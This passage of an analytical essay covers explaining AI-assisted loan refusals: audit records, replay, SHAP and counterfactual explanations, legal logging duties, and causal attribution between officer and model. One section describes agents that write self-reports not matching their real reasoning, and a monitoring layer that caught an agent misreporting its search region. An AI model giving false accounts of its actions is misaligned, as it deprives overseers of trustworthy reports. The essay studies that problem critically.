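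The project's sample answer to an applicant whose case was reviewed describes the officer's decision as "based on" those same kinds of material. That is a strong claim to make from links added by software. In the published graph, the whole assessment, including the officer's review, takes less than half a second because no real officer took part, yet the graph labels the review as human-led. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine whether a person's involvement was meaningful. They also note that data can enter the pipeline without affecting the result, and that the model remains a black box in their graph.

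A follow-up project turned the approach into a general procedure. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022) starts from the explanations that an organisation owes and works back to the data it must capture. The team tried the procedure on simulated credit card and school place decisions. The school case needed 12 sentences and took an estimated 3.2 person-days, or about two hours per sentence. The credit card case needed 34 sentences and took an estimated 29.6 person-days, which included building some of the shared software. Three of the paper's authors did the engineering, and the estimates are based on the dates of their code changes. The estimates exclude the legal analysis and the work of connecting the software to a real lender's systems, which could easily take longer than the rest.

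The engineers revised earlier work 13 times, sometimes because the record lacked the data for a sentence they were trying to produce. In those cases, they changed what the system recorded. This was easy because the decisions were simulated, but a bank that discovered the same gap after a complaint could fix it only for future applicants.

### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, argue that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and relevant internal states, so that investigators can discover how and why a robot caused an accident. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that the recorder should capture the internal states of a robot's "ethical governor", the part that does its ethical reasoning. The paper leaves open what exactly to record, how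 often, over what period and how to protect privacy.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) offers a draft standard that settles some of this for robots that interact with people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording can't affect what the robot does. Each record has a date, a time and a checksum, which is a short code that no longer matches if the data change. The specified checksum is non-cryptographic, so it is good at catching accidental damage but wouldn't stop someone from altering a record and computing a new code. That would be a serious weakness for a bank, which keeps the evidence about its own conduct.

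When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. This works for a robot accident that people notice immediately, but a loan applicant may not complain for months, and by then the record may have been overwritten. The draft standard also has fields for sensors, motors, and the robot's decision and the reason for it, but they are all optional, so a robot could meet the standard without recording any reasons.

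One suggested use of the recorder is to let a robot answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?" According to a footnote, the robot's control system would then have to read its own recorder, which breaks the one-way rule. A bank could avoid this by having separate software read the log. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues describe the recorder's data as material for a wider investigation. That seems right for the loan too, because a recorder attached only to the model would capture nothing about the officer's screen.

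### Running the old case again

With a good enough record, the bank can run the model again on the old application. If it gets 0.48 again, it can be fairly confident that it has the right model and inputs, and it can then change the savings figure to see how the score responds. If it gets 0.53, something is missing or has changed, and any explanation drawn from the rerun may be about a different calculation.

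To repeat the calculation behind a decision, the bank needs the application form, the code that converts its data, the trained model, the model's settings and the versions of the surrounding software. It needs the code because the model may not receive the values on the form. In the 2020 loan graph, the applicant's income is $90,000, but the model received its logarithm, 4.95. It also received a credit score of 702, the midpoint of a range from 700 to 704. The graph records the operating system and the version of the programming language.

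A replay can still fail for several reasons. If a bank saved only the model's name, or an outside supplier has withdrawn the old version, the rerun may test a newer model. If the record contains a query to a credit agency but not the reply, repeating the query will return today's data.

Language models usually choose each piece of text partly by chance, so the same application could produce advice to refuse on one run and to approve on the next. Saving the random seed, the number that fixes those choices, helps only if the bank controls the software that uses it. Even then, small numerical differences between runs can change the text. Running the model a hundred times would let the bank estimate how often it recommends refusal for this applicant, but might not recover the output used in the original decision. The bank therefore needs to save that output even if it expects to be able to replay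 the case.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes three ways to replay a past run of an AI agent, a system in which a language model plans a task and uses software tools to carry it out. "Narrate" steps through the record without running anything. "Live" repeats the original plan on current systems, and Vispute and Kadam expect different results because the world has changed. "Mock" reruns the reasoning but supplies the saved results of the original tool calls.

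Mock replay removes the problem of changed data sources. But it is meant to test a new model or prompt on an old case, so it shows what the replacement would have done. It also has saved results only for the calls that the original agent made. If the new model tries to open a bank statement that the old one never opened, there is no result to return. No replay mode can repeat the officer's review, because the officer can't read the file again as if for the first time.

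### When an AI agent writes down its own reasons

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with an agent that collects documents, checks them and recommends a decision. A log of its tool calls would show which documents it opened but might not show why. Vispute and Kadam, who work at Oracle, propose an Agent Execution Record to record the reasons too. At every step, the agent fills in structured fields for why it took the action (intent), what it concluded from the result (observation) and how that changes its strategy (inference). The record also keeps each version of the plan, the evidence for the final verdict, the chain of authority under which the agent acted, and the text it retrieved.

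Their main example is an agent that investigates a database failure. It first rules out a fault in the system that translates names into network addresses, then finds that one server isn't accepting connections, revises its plan and traces the failure to a lack of memory. They imagine two runs that check the server connections with identical tool calls, one in which the agent is working through every layer of the system in order and another in which it has noticed a clue in the error message. They conclude that the agent must record its intent at the time, because nobody can recover it from the tool calls.

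Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that the agent writes these fields itself, so it may construct a coherent story that doesn't match how it reached its decision, or fill the fields with plausible but empty text. Recording the reason at the time does little to fix this. In their own example, if both runs wrote "checking each layer in order", the records would agree, but one would be false. Writing the reason down immediately has some value because it prevents later revision, but the record is still a self-report, like the officer's note.

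The paper therefore adds a separate verification layer that records what the agent does without relying on its account. One program intercepts messages between the agent and its tools, another logs every command it runs, and a third watches for changes to files. The agent can read these logs but can't alter them. After each session, software compares them with the agent's own record and calculates a fidelity score between 0 and 1. In one case, the agent reported searching in the Montreal region when its request had specified Ashburn.

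This check covers only the agent's actions. For the loan, it could show that the agent claimed to have checked the applicant's savings but never opened the statement. If the agent did open it, the check can't show that savings were the reason for the recommendation. Readers could easily mistake a high fidelity score for proof that the stated reasons are true, so the bank should report it as a score for the agent's account of its actions.

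The proposal has not yet been properly tested. The paper reports early use on one production agent and sets out an evaluation plan, but full results are still to come. Finding the cause of a failure in such logs is a separate and difficult task.

### Legal duties to keep records

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. These duties are in Chapter III, so they apply to credit scoring only from December 2027. If the Article 86 right to an explanation already applies, a bank may have to explain decisions for more than a year before the Act requires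 it to keep logs of them.

The required logs are meant to help people detect risks and monitor the system, and the Act doesn't list the facts needed to explain an individual refusal. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. A credit-scoring log could meet the general requirement without recording anything about the officer.

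Colorado law requires longer retention. Deployers must keep records for at least three years after a consequential decision, and developers for at least three years after creating them. The duty covers only records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance". For developers, these include version identifiers, changelogs and notices of material updates. For deployers, they "may include" version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of certain changes.

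The Colorado text doesn't expressly require a deployer to record the score, what the officer saw on screen or how long the officer spent. A bank would probably need some of these records to show that it described the technology's role accurately. Under the law, a person who reviews a refusal should also consider relevant primary evidence, but only if it is "available", so a bank that saves little limits what the reviewer can consider.

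Software defaults may not match either period. By default, the reference version of the Agent Execution Record keeps 50 investigations and deletes records after 14 days unless someone marks a record for keeping. A bank that never changed these settings could lose the evidence before the applicant complained.

### How much to record

Storage is unlikely to be the main expense. Vispute and Kadam estimate that a record of a ten-step investigation takes up 25 to 130 kilobytes, compared with about 560 for repeated snapshots of the agent's full state, though they based this on a stylised example. Deciding what to record and connecting the recording tools to existing systems will cost more, but the bank can reduce that cost by doing this work before the system goes live.

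Privacy is a stronger reason to limit what is recorded and kept. The simulated loan graph holds the applicant's income, job title, partial postcode and credit history in one connected file. The draft robot standard allows audio clips and camera images, which may capture bystanders. The GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what their purpose needs and to keep it no longer than necessary. So a bank can justify keeping the inputs behind a refusal until the time for complaints has passed, but would struggle to justify keeping everything indefinitely in case someone asks. Vispute and Kadam allow for removing sensitive fields from records kept long term. This protects the applicant's data, but a bank that removes the savings figure can no longer replay the case.

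The overseer has a privacy interest too. Timestamps that show a 40-second review would also let a manager rank officers by speed or discipline them for disagreeing with the model. If officers learn that short reviews look bad, some will leave files open while they do something else, and the times will no longer be useful evidence. But the record can also protect officers. If it shows that the screen displayed "refuse" in red and hid the savings statement behind two menus, the bank should not be able to blame the officer's carelessness alone.

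In most cases, the bank can save the version of the screen layout, the data displayed and a list of the documents opened, then rebuild the officer's view if a dispute arises, without keeping video of the screen. It can store a staff number in place of the officer's name, let only complaint handlers and investigators match the two, and bar managers from using the timings for routine performance reviews. The applicant needs to know that someone with the authority to approve the loan reviewed the file, which the bank can confirm without naming the officer.

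## How can the answer explain what the model did, and can its reader check it?

A bank that kept the inputs, the model and the threshold can rerun an old application and get the same score. It then has to turn the calculation into a few sentences for the applicant. It can describe a change that would have led to a different result, or it can state how much each input moved the score. Both are easy to work out by hand on a small model, so suppose that the bank in the invented loan case uses this formula, with money in thousands:

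score = 0.30 + 0.004 × income + 0.01 × savings − 0.06 × missed payments

The applicant earns 50, has savings of 4 and has missed one payment. The score is 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.04 − 0.06 = 0.48, which is 0.12 below the threshold of 0.60.

Every extra thousand in savings adds 0.01, so the applicant would have reached 0.60 with savings of 16. This is a counterfactual explanation, and others are also true. An income of 80 would also have been enough. A clean payment record alone would have raised the score only to 0.54, but a clean record together with savings of 10 would have been enough. Any of the sufficient changes would have turned the model's recommendation into approval, though the officer could still have refused.

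For the other kind of answer, the bank needs someone to compare the applicant with. Suppose the average applicant earns 60, has savings of 10, has missed 0.5 payments and scores 0.61.

| Input | This applicant | Average applicant | Calculation | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 | 60 | 0.004 × (50 − 60) | −0.04 |
| Savings | 4 | 10 | 0.01 × (4 − 10) | −0.06 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −0.06 × (1 − 0.5) | −0.03 |
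| Score | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.48 − 0.61 | −0.13 |

The three attributions add up to the difference between the two scores. Savings account for the largest part, so the bank could fairly write that low savings contributed most to this applicant's below-average score.

### The same two methods on any model

Real credit models may have dozens of inputs and no short formula, so software finds a counterfactual explanation by trying altered versions of the application until the model's result changes. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes strong counterfactuals from weak ones. A strong counterfactual is the nearest altered application with a different result, so it guarantees that any smaller change would have left the result as it was. A weak counterfactual is any altered application with a different result. "You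 would have been approved with savings of 30" is a true but needlessly discouraging weak counterfactual for the loan. Practical software searches nearby and stops when it finds an altered application with a different result, so it produces weak counterfactuals.

"Nearest" also depends on how the software measures distance. If it treated a thousand in savings and one missed payment as equally large changes, the nearest approved version of this applicant would earn about 129 more, have about 323 more in savings, and have minus 0.94 missed payments, which is impossible. Someone has to specify which changes are possible and how to weigh them against each other.

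The usual method for attributions is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The software starts with the average score of a set of reference applicants. It then replaces all their incomes with this applicant's income, leaves their other data unchanged, and measures how much the average changes. Next it replaces their savings as well, and continues until every input matches this applicant's and the average equals this applicant's own score. Since the order of the replacements can affect the result, SHAP averages over all possible orders.

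In symbols, let v(S) be the average score when the inputs in the set S have this applicant's values. For a model with d inputs, the attribution for input j is the sum, over every set S that leaves out j, of

s! (d − s − 1)! / d! × (v(S with j) − v(S))

where s is the number of inputs in S. The attributions always add up to the applicant's score minus the average score. In the loan formula each input makes its own separate contribution, so the order makes no difference and SHAP gives exactly the figures in the table.

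### Different main reasons from one calculation

Even on this formula, the two methods can give different answers about which input mattered most. The applicant could reach the threshold by quadrupling savings alone or by raising income alone by 60%, to 80. Software that looks for the smallest proportional change will therefore select income, while SHAP gives savings the largest attribution. Missed payments have an attribution of −0.03, but they will never appear in a counterfactual that changes a single input, because a clean record alone wouldn't have been enough to reach the threshold.

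Both calculations are correct, but they use different foils. The counterfactual addresses "why refuse rather than approve?", and the attributions address "why 0.48 rather than the average?" The applicant asked only "why?" and may have had neither foil in mind.

The attributions also depend on the reference group. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with people it recently approved, who on average earn 75, have savings of 6 and have missed no payments. Their average score is 0.66. The attributions become −0.10 for income, −0.02 for savings and −0.06 for missed payments. Savings drop from first place to last, although the applicant's data, the formula and the score have not changed. A letter that gives savings as "the main reason" is therefore incomplete unless it also identifies the reference group.

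*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) shows the same effect on an artificial dataset with two groups of people. SHAP gave nearly all the weight to one feature when the reference data came from one group, and nearly all to the other feature when the reference data included everyone.

They also compared methods on ordinary public data. They used four attribution methods to explain one model's prediction about one person. SHAP attributed a large share to the first of 12 features, while a counterfactual method rated the ninth most important. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. These are small demonstrations, several of them about single individuals, and they don't show how often methods disagree in a working bank. But a bank with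 20 inputs will evidently have many true explanations to choose from.

Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a result. That seems right if "reason" means a ranking of the inputs, but there is still a fact about what the model did. It turned particular inputs into 0.48 by a definite calculation, and a statement about that calculation can be false. For example, the bank would be wrong to claim that savings of 12 would have been enough.

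Some true reasons are also missing from the model's inputs. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic model that has a patient's age as an input but not whether the patient smokes. An explanation of this model can include age but never smoking. Similarly, if the loan applicant's savings are low because of a recent hospital bill, nobody can learn that by analyzing the formula.

### Jagged boundaries and interacting inputs

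Under the loan formula, more savings always help, and similar applicants get similar scores. A complex model doesn't have to behave this way. It might approve someone with savings of 16 and refuse the same person with savings of 17 because of a quirk in the training data.

Bordt and colleagues tested how much counterfactuals depend on such details. They trained two kinds of model on the German credit data, then used one to generate counterfactuals for a typical person who got the same result from both. Fewer than half of those counterfactuals worked on the other model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a person who got the same prediction from both. So if a bank replaces its model with an equally accurate one, its old advice may become wrong even if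 few decisions change.

Using a breast cancer dataset, they compared the SHAP explanations of a classifier that was 96% accurate with those of the same classifier trained on random labels, which gave it nothing real to learn. The explanations were hard to tell apart, so a plausible-looking list of attributions is not evidence that the model is any good.

Interactions cause a different problem. Suppose the bank adds a bonus of 0.12 to its formula for applicants who have both savings of at least 10 and no missed payments. This applicant meets neither condition, so they lose the whole bonus compared with a reference applicant who meets both. SHAP divides that loss between savings and the missed payment. Whichever goes in first accounts for all of it, since the bonus disappears as soon as one condition fails, and averaging over the two orders gives each −0.06. Saving more would restore none of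 the bonus unless the applicant also had no missed payments, but someone who reads that low savings took away 0.06 of it might expect to get that much back by saving more.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, found a case of this kind in a model that predicts heart disease. They plotted the SHAP value of age for one patient and the 50 most similar patients. The values rose with age, so a doctor would naturally conclude that the model predicts a higher risk for older patients. But when they changed only the first patient's age and reran the model, the predicted risk fell. The plot shows only the attribution for age, but changing the patient's age can also change the attributions of other features, such as chest pain during exercise.

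With a less regular model, the plot showed no consistent pattern. Age had a positive attribution for some patients and a negative one for others of about the same age. A reader can therefore infer almost nothing about one patient from another patient's attribution in such a plot.

SHAP has another weakness, which matters most when the bank is dishonest. It swaps one input at a time, which creates imaginary applicants, such as someone with a very high income and no savings. If no real applicant looks like this, the bank can make the model give such people any score it likes, and so change the attributions without affecting anyone's loan.

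### Explanations that tell the reader nothing about the model

The 2025 paper by Günther and colleagues draws a general result from these scattered failures. Researchers often ask whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it really depends on the model, but the paper points out that a faithful explanation can still be useless. An example is "The model refused you because its output was refuse." A good explanation should also let the reader learn something about the model that they didn't know from its output.

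The definition compares two groups of models. The first contains the models that the bank might be using, given what the reader already knows, and that give this applicant 0.48. The second contains only those models in the first group that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the second group is less flexible than the first.

The paper measures flexibility with Rademacher complexity, a standard tool in machine learning theory. The calculation draws people at random and labels each of them +1 or −1 by coin toss. It then finds the model in the group whose outputs best match these labels and records how good the match is. The group's complexity is the average match over many draws. If the models still possible after the explanation can match random labels as well as those possible before it, the explanation has placed no real limit on how the bank's model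 treats other people.

In the invented loan example, how much the three attributions reveal about the model depends on what the applicant already knows. An applicant who knows that the model is a weighted sum, and who has the average applicant's figures, can work out the entire model. An attribution of −0.04 for an income 10 below average means a weight of 0.004. The other two weights follow in the same way, and the score then gives the constant of 0.30. But if the applicant knows only that the bank uses a decision tree, which could have any number of branches, the same three attributions are uninformative.

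The proof for decision trees uses the fact that SHAP attributions depend on the overall average score and on how the model treats people who share at least one exact value with the applicant. A tree with unlimited branches can isolate any other people in tiny regions and treat them in any way without changing those quantities. The proof for counterfactuals is simpler. If the reader learns that savings of 16 lead to approval, they know the result at one point, but a sufficiently flexible model can produce that result and do anything elsewhere.

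Both methods become informative when the reader has some assurance that the model is simple. SHAP is informative for trees with a limited number of levels, if the test uses enough people. Weak counterfactuals are informative for such trees too, and for models whose score can't change faster than a known rate between similar people, if the reader also learns the score at the counterfactual. But if each input has a separate effect that can jump up and down without limit, SHAP isn't informative, even though SHAP describes the contributions correctly.

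The paper's title somewhat overstates the result, since the paper also proves that some explanations are informative for very complex models. These include strong counterfactuals and rules of the form "everyone in this range gets the same result", if the rules hold without exceptions. Both kinds of explanation cover a region rather than a single point, but practical software rarely guarantees that an explanation holds across a whole region.

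The paper also discusses the objection that an applicant may not care how the model treats other people and may only want to know about their own case. "With savings of 16 and everything else the same, the model would have recommended approval" is true of that case, whatever the model does elsewhere. Günther and colleagues reply that a method can hardly be judged on one explanation alone, and that these methods all probe the model at other points anyway. I think the better reply is that everything else never stays the same.

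An applicant who saves another 12 thousand but misses one more payment in the meantime ends up at 0.54, still below the threshold.

Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that these methods, in their current form, could be appropriate under the AI Act. That conclusion goes further than the mathematical result supports, because Article 86 doesn't require an explanation of how the model treats everyone else, and a counterfactual may be enough under the GDPR. The result is still a strong reason not to use a single counterfactual as advice for the future, or a single set of attributions as evidence that the model is fair.

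### Explanation cards

In their 2026 paper, Günther and colleagues propose that the organisation providing an explanation should attach a card listing which conclusions the reader can safely draw from it. They reason that the bank can examine its own model and the applicant can't, so the bank should work out which conclusions are safe.

The paper imagines a woman of 32 who earns $50,000, has $4,000 in her account and learns that she needs $14,000. She plans to earn a little more, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan rests on assumptions that the counterfactual itself doesn't support, and the paper turns them into three conditions:

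- **Monotonicity:** going further in the suggested direction never undoes the approval.
- **Stability of the counterfactual:** there is a range of values around the suggested one, covering every input, within which the model always approves.
- **Stability around the input:** there is a range around the applicant's present values within which the model refuses everyone now and would approve everyone who made the same change.

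A counterfactual that meets either stability condition is informative in the 2025 paper's sense, even if the model could be any continuous function. Monotonicity alone doesn't make a counterfactual informative in this sense.

The example card for a loan comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data from the Deutsche Mark era. It advises an applicant without savings to open a savings account and put 100 DM in it. According to the card, this works as long as the savings stay above 100 DM and the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference, but a change of job or in the number of dependants might. The card also states that similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings, get the same refusal and advice.

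The warning about the checking account will puzzle most readers. The range on the card comes from a single end point of the tree, so it marks where the guarantee stops. An applicant who opens a checking account might still get the loan. A bank that copied this wording could needlessly scare people away from opening one.

The obvious answer for the invented loan, savings of 16, isn't a stable counterfactual. It puts the applicant exactly on the threshold, so the smallest pay cut would bring back the refusal. The bank could give a much better answer, only one sentence longer, by starting from savings of 20, which give a score of 0.64 and leave some room. It could then state that the model will recommend approval as long as income is at least 45, savings are at least 18 and there is no further missed payment. In the worst case within those limits, the score is 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.60.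 The bank could add that applicants with one missed payment, an income of 45 to 55 and savings of 3 to 5 would get the same advice.

For SHAP, the paper proposes a card for the doctor using the heart disease model. It shows the attributions of the 50 most similar patients and two dotted lines. The software draws the lines by changing the age of each of these patients in turn, rerunning the model, and marking the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. The doctor can read the plot as the effect of age only if the lines are close together. In some of the paper's examples they are very far apart, so the card is useful only as a warning against that reading.

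Nobody has yet tested the cards on their intended readers, and the paper leaves that to future work. The loan card was easy to produce because a decision tree has explicit cut-off points that software can read off. For a forest of many trees or a neural network, the bank would need another way to establish the range, and the range might be tiny.

"Informative" is also a weak requirement. The paper proves that SHAP attributions are informative if the total amount by which they may vary within a region is small enough. For a score of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, any total below 0.52 is small enough. But a total of 0.50 would allow the scores of similar applicants to lie anywhere from 0 to 0.98, which is too wide a range to call stable. The size of the range on the card therefore matters more than the proof that there is one.

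The conditions also assume that the model stays the same. A bank that retrains its model or raises its threshold next year can make a correct card useless, so the card should say how long the bank will honor it. The card also explains only the model's part in the refusal, not the officer's.

### When the bank picks the explanation

Everything so far assumes that the bank wants the applicant to understand. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as when developers look for faults in their own model, from adversarial ones, where the two sides have opposing interests. A loan refusal is an adversarial setting because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the bank, which gives the bank a reason to provide one that is hard to challenge.

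It can do this without lying. It can choose the method, its settings, the reference group and, to some extent, the model itself, since many models will be about equally accurate. It can give a respectable technical justification for each choice.

Suppose that another, less honest bank takes 0.15 off the score of everyone who lives in a certain district. Apart from this deduction, its real formula differs from the first bank's only in starting at 0.45 instead of 0.30. The applicant lives in the district and scores 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.04 − 0.06 − 0.15 = 0.48. If the bank calculates attributions against all its applicants, the district will probably stand out. If it uses only applicants from the same district, the attribution for the district is exactly zero, because everyone in the reference group lives there. The bank can defend this choice by saying that it compared the applicant with similar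 people.

A bank that is willing to lie can hide discrimination even more effectively by explaining a model it didn't use for the decision. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare this to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. In the method they describe, the provider makes the decision with a discriminatory model. It then builds a second model that uses only permitted inputs and gives the same result for this one person, and explains that model instead.

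In the loan case, the second model is the formula at the start of this section. The applicant can put in 50, 4 and 1 and get 0.48. The applicant can also increase their savings to 16, reapply and get a recommendation to approve, since the real formula also gives 0.60 for someone in the district with those savings. Every check the applicant can make will succeed, and none will reveal that the real formula uses the district.

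Le Merrer and Trédan prove that this is always possible. One person with one answer can check that the data are theirs and that the stated reason fits the result, but not whether the same reason would lead to the same result for somebody else. A suitable second model is also easy to find, because for any particular person, half of all possible yes-or-no rules that use only permitted inputs give the required result. Explanation cards don't solve this, because the dishonest bank could issue a card with the ranges worked out above, and everything on it about savings and income would be true for someone who stays in the district.

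### Comparing cases

Comparing two people exposes the lie. An applicant from outside the district who also earns 50, has savings of 4 and has missed one payment scores 0.63, and the model recommends approval. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people with the same permitted inputs but different results an incoherent pair. One such pair proves that the model used something other than those inputs, and a model that relies on forbidden inputs always has at least one.

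In a human-supervised system, the comparison has to be between scores or recommendations, because two officers may treat identical files differently. The bank may also have changed its model or threshold between the two dates. Without records of these differences, the bank can explain away almost any case where similar applicants got different outcomes. A colleague who earns the same and got the loan isn't enough evidence, because a difference in savings could explain the result.

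To see how hard such pairs are to find, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German credit data and treated four inputs as forbidden: employment, age, being a foreigner, and a combined input for sex and marital status. They then replaced these inputs in real profiles with other people's values. Replacing all four changed the result in 4.25% of cases on average, while replacing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%.

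From these rates they calculate that a tester would need 160 pairs for all four inputs, and 2,555 for sex and marital status alone, to be 99% sure of catching the model. Those figures are actually for 99.9% confidence. At 99%, the same rates give about 107 and 1,704 pairs. Either way, no applicant can send a bank a hundred altered applications, and the bank could block anyone who tried. For a regulator with direct access to the model, a few thousand queries are very little work. So the result, which the paper presents as bad news, is bad mainly for individuals. The experiment is also old and uses small models, and the rates will differ between models.

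Applicants can do something in between by pooling their answers. The loan formula has four unknown numbers, so four sufficiently different applicants can work it out from their data and scores, and a fifth can test it. The dishonest bank's scores will generally not fit any single formula of this kind if the five come from both inside and outside the district, but they will fit perfectly if all five are neighbours. With a complex model, applicants who pool their answers can still find an incoherent pair, but only if two of them happen to match on every permitted input. The comparison scores that the expert in the Vienna case asked for, but that the Court didn't adopt, would have made this kind of check easier.

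### What an examiner with access can do

Bordt and colleagues consider two levels of access for an outside examiner, such as a regulator or an auditor. At the lower level, the examiner knows what the inputs are and can submit data for invented applicants to see the model's results and explanations. At the higher level, the examiner also gets the source code and the training data.

The lower level is enough to expose the dishonest bank. The examiner submits the same applicant twice, changing only the district, and gets 0.48 and 0.63. The list of inputs must be complete, because an examiner who doesn't know that the model uses district won't vary it. The examiner can also run many test applicants through the model and compare approval rates between groups. This may reveal discrimination even when the model uses another input that is only correlated with district or sex.

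For this reason, Bordt and colleagues advise examiners to ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly. That is good advice for finding discrimination, but it is less convincing for checking whether the bank gave this applicant a true answer, since the examiner then has to compare the answer with the model. The examiner can test a counterfactual by setting savings to 16, leaving the other inputs alone and seeing whether the score reaches 0.60. The examiner can also repeat the calculation behind an attribution if the bank has disclosed the method and the reference group, but no amount of access will show whether that was the right reference group.

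An examiner also has to check that the model being tested is the one the bank used. The bank could hand over a clean model and use a different one on its customers. The examiner would catch this by rerunning a sample of real applications from the log and comparing the new scores with the logged ones, provided the bank couldn't rewrite the log.

Full access also lets the examiner look for hidden rules in the code and retrain the model with other settings. But this takes time and skill that many authorities lack, and it doesn't produce a "correct" explanation to hold the bank to. If several models were equally accurate and the bank chose one whose explanations are convenient for it, the examiner will struggle to show that the choice was improper.

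Bordt and colleagues say one way to reduce the bank's freedom is to require models simple enough to read. They expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this against a provider with something to hide. A short formula would not protect applicants if the dishonest bank could send each of them a different one. The bank would have much less freedom if it had to publish a single formula for everyone in advance, because the first applicant from another district to check their own score would find that it didn't match the formula. Banks will resist this requirement because applicants could tailor their finances to the formula and competitors could copy it.

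## How can the answer tell whether the human or the model caused the outcome?

Rerunning the model can establish what produced the recommendation. But the refusal also depended on the officer, and nobody can rerun the officer.

The usual starting point is the but-for test, which counts one thing as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. The officer's click on "confirm" passes this test, because the bank would have made the loan if the officer had approved it. But the same is true of every confirmed refusal, so the click doesn't help explain this one. The applicant presumably wants to know whether the officer clicked because of the model's advice or because of their own view of the file.

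Suppose the officer is cautious and refuses whenever the model advises it or the savings look too small, and in this case both were true. Either reason alone would have led the officer to refuse, so neither the model's advice nor the officer's judgement is a but-for cause of the refusal, although it is hard to believe that neither contributed to it.

### Actual causes

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a well-known example of this problem. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, yet most people would call her throw the cause.

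Halpern's definition of an actual cause is meant to handle such cases. An investigator lists the relevant facts as variables and writes an equation for each one, which determines its value from the others. A fact, or a set of facts, is an actual cause of the outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The fact and the outcome both occurred.
2. The investigator can hold some of the other variables at the values they actually had, then change the fact so that the outcome no longer occurs.
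3. The set contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

Suzy's throw meets the second condition and Billy's does not. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and if the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle stays intact. Removing Billy's throw makes no difference, whatever the investigator holds fixed. The investigator may also hold nothing fixed, which turns the second condition into the but-for test. Any single event that passes that test is therefore also an actual cause.

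The loan officer could have reached the same decision in several ways. In each row below, the model recommended refusal, and the officer's own standards also favoured it.

| How the officer works | But-for cause | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious: refuses if either the advice or their own judgement favours refusal | Neither | The advice and the judgement together |
| Lenient: refuses only if both favour refusal | Each | Each |
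| Hurried: follows advice to refuse without reading the file, and reads it only when the advice is to approve | Neither | The advice |

With the cautious officer, the investigator has to change both facts to get an approval, so each is only part of a cause. The hurried officer's case is like that of Suzy and Billy. This officer would have read the file and refused if the model had advised approval, but never read it. If the investigator changes the advice while holding fixed that the file went unread, the officer no longer refuses. The officer's strict standards are like Billy's rock, since they would have led to the refusal but were never applied.

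The list of documents that the officer opened therefore matters more than the note "insufficient savings", which any of the three might have typed. If the officer never opened the savings statement and the screen didn't display the figure, the hurried officer is the best match. If the officer did open it, the record still isn't enough to tell the cautious officer from the lenient one, because those two act differently only when their own judgement differs from the advice.

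Earlier versions of the definition also let the investigator set other variables to values they never had. Under those versions, the advice and the cautious officer's judgement are each a full cause. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the new version is a cause under both older ones. A bank that writes "the advice contributed to the refusal" is therefore correct under all three versions, provided it has described the officer correctly. Halpern also says that he knows of no convincing way to prove any definition right, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful.

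Equations alone don't always match people's judgements about causes. Halpern gives the example of a bodyguard who puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. The older versions count the antidote as a cause of the drinker's survival, which most people would reject. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) addresses such problems by adding information about what normally happens. Similarly, a bank's fraud check on an honest application shouldn't count as a cause of its approval merely because the check would have mattered if the applicant had been a fraudster.

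The choice of variables can also change which events count as causes. In another of Halpern's examples, lightning and an arsonist's match would each have been enough to burn down a forest, so they are joint causes. If the investigator adds a variable for "the match started the fire without any lightning" and rewrites the equation for the fire to use it, the lightning becomes the only cause, even though the fire itself is the same. Halpern considers this desirable, because the extra variable shows that the investigator cares specifically about whether lightning was responsible.

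A bank could also abuse the choice of variables in a dispute over a loan. If it wanted to blame the officer, it could add a variable for "the advice led to refusal without any support from the officer's judgement", which would make the cautious officer's judgement the sole cause. Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, warn that such modelling is highly subjective and that its conclusions are always relative to the model. The bank should therefore disclose which variables it used, and include a variable for how the refusal came about only if it has evidence of that variable's value.

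### How responsible was each of them?

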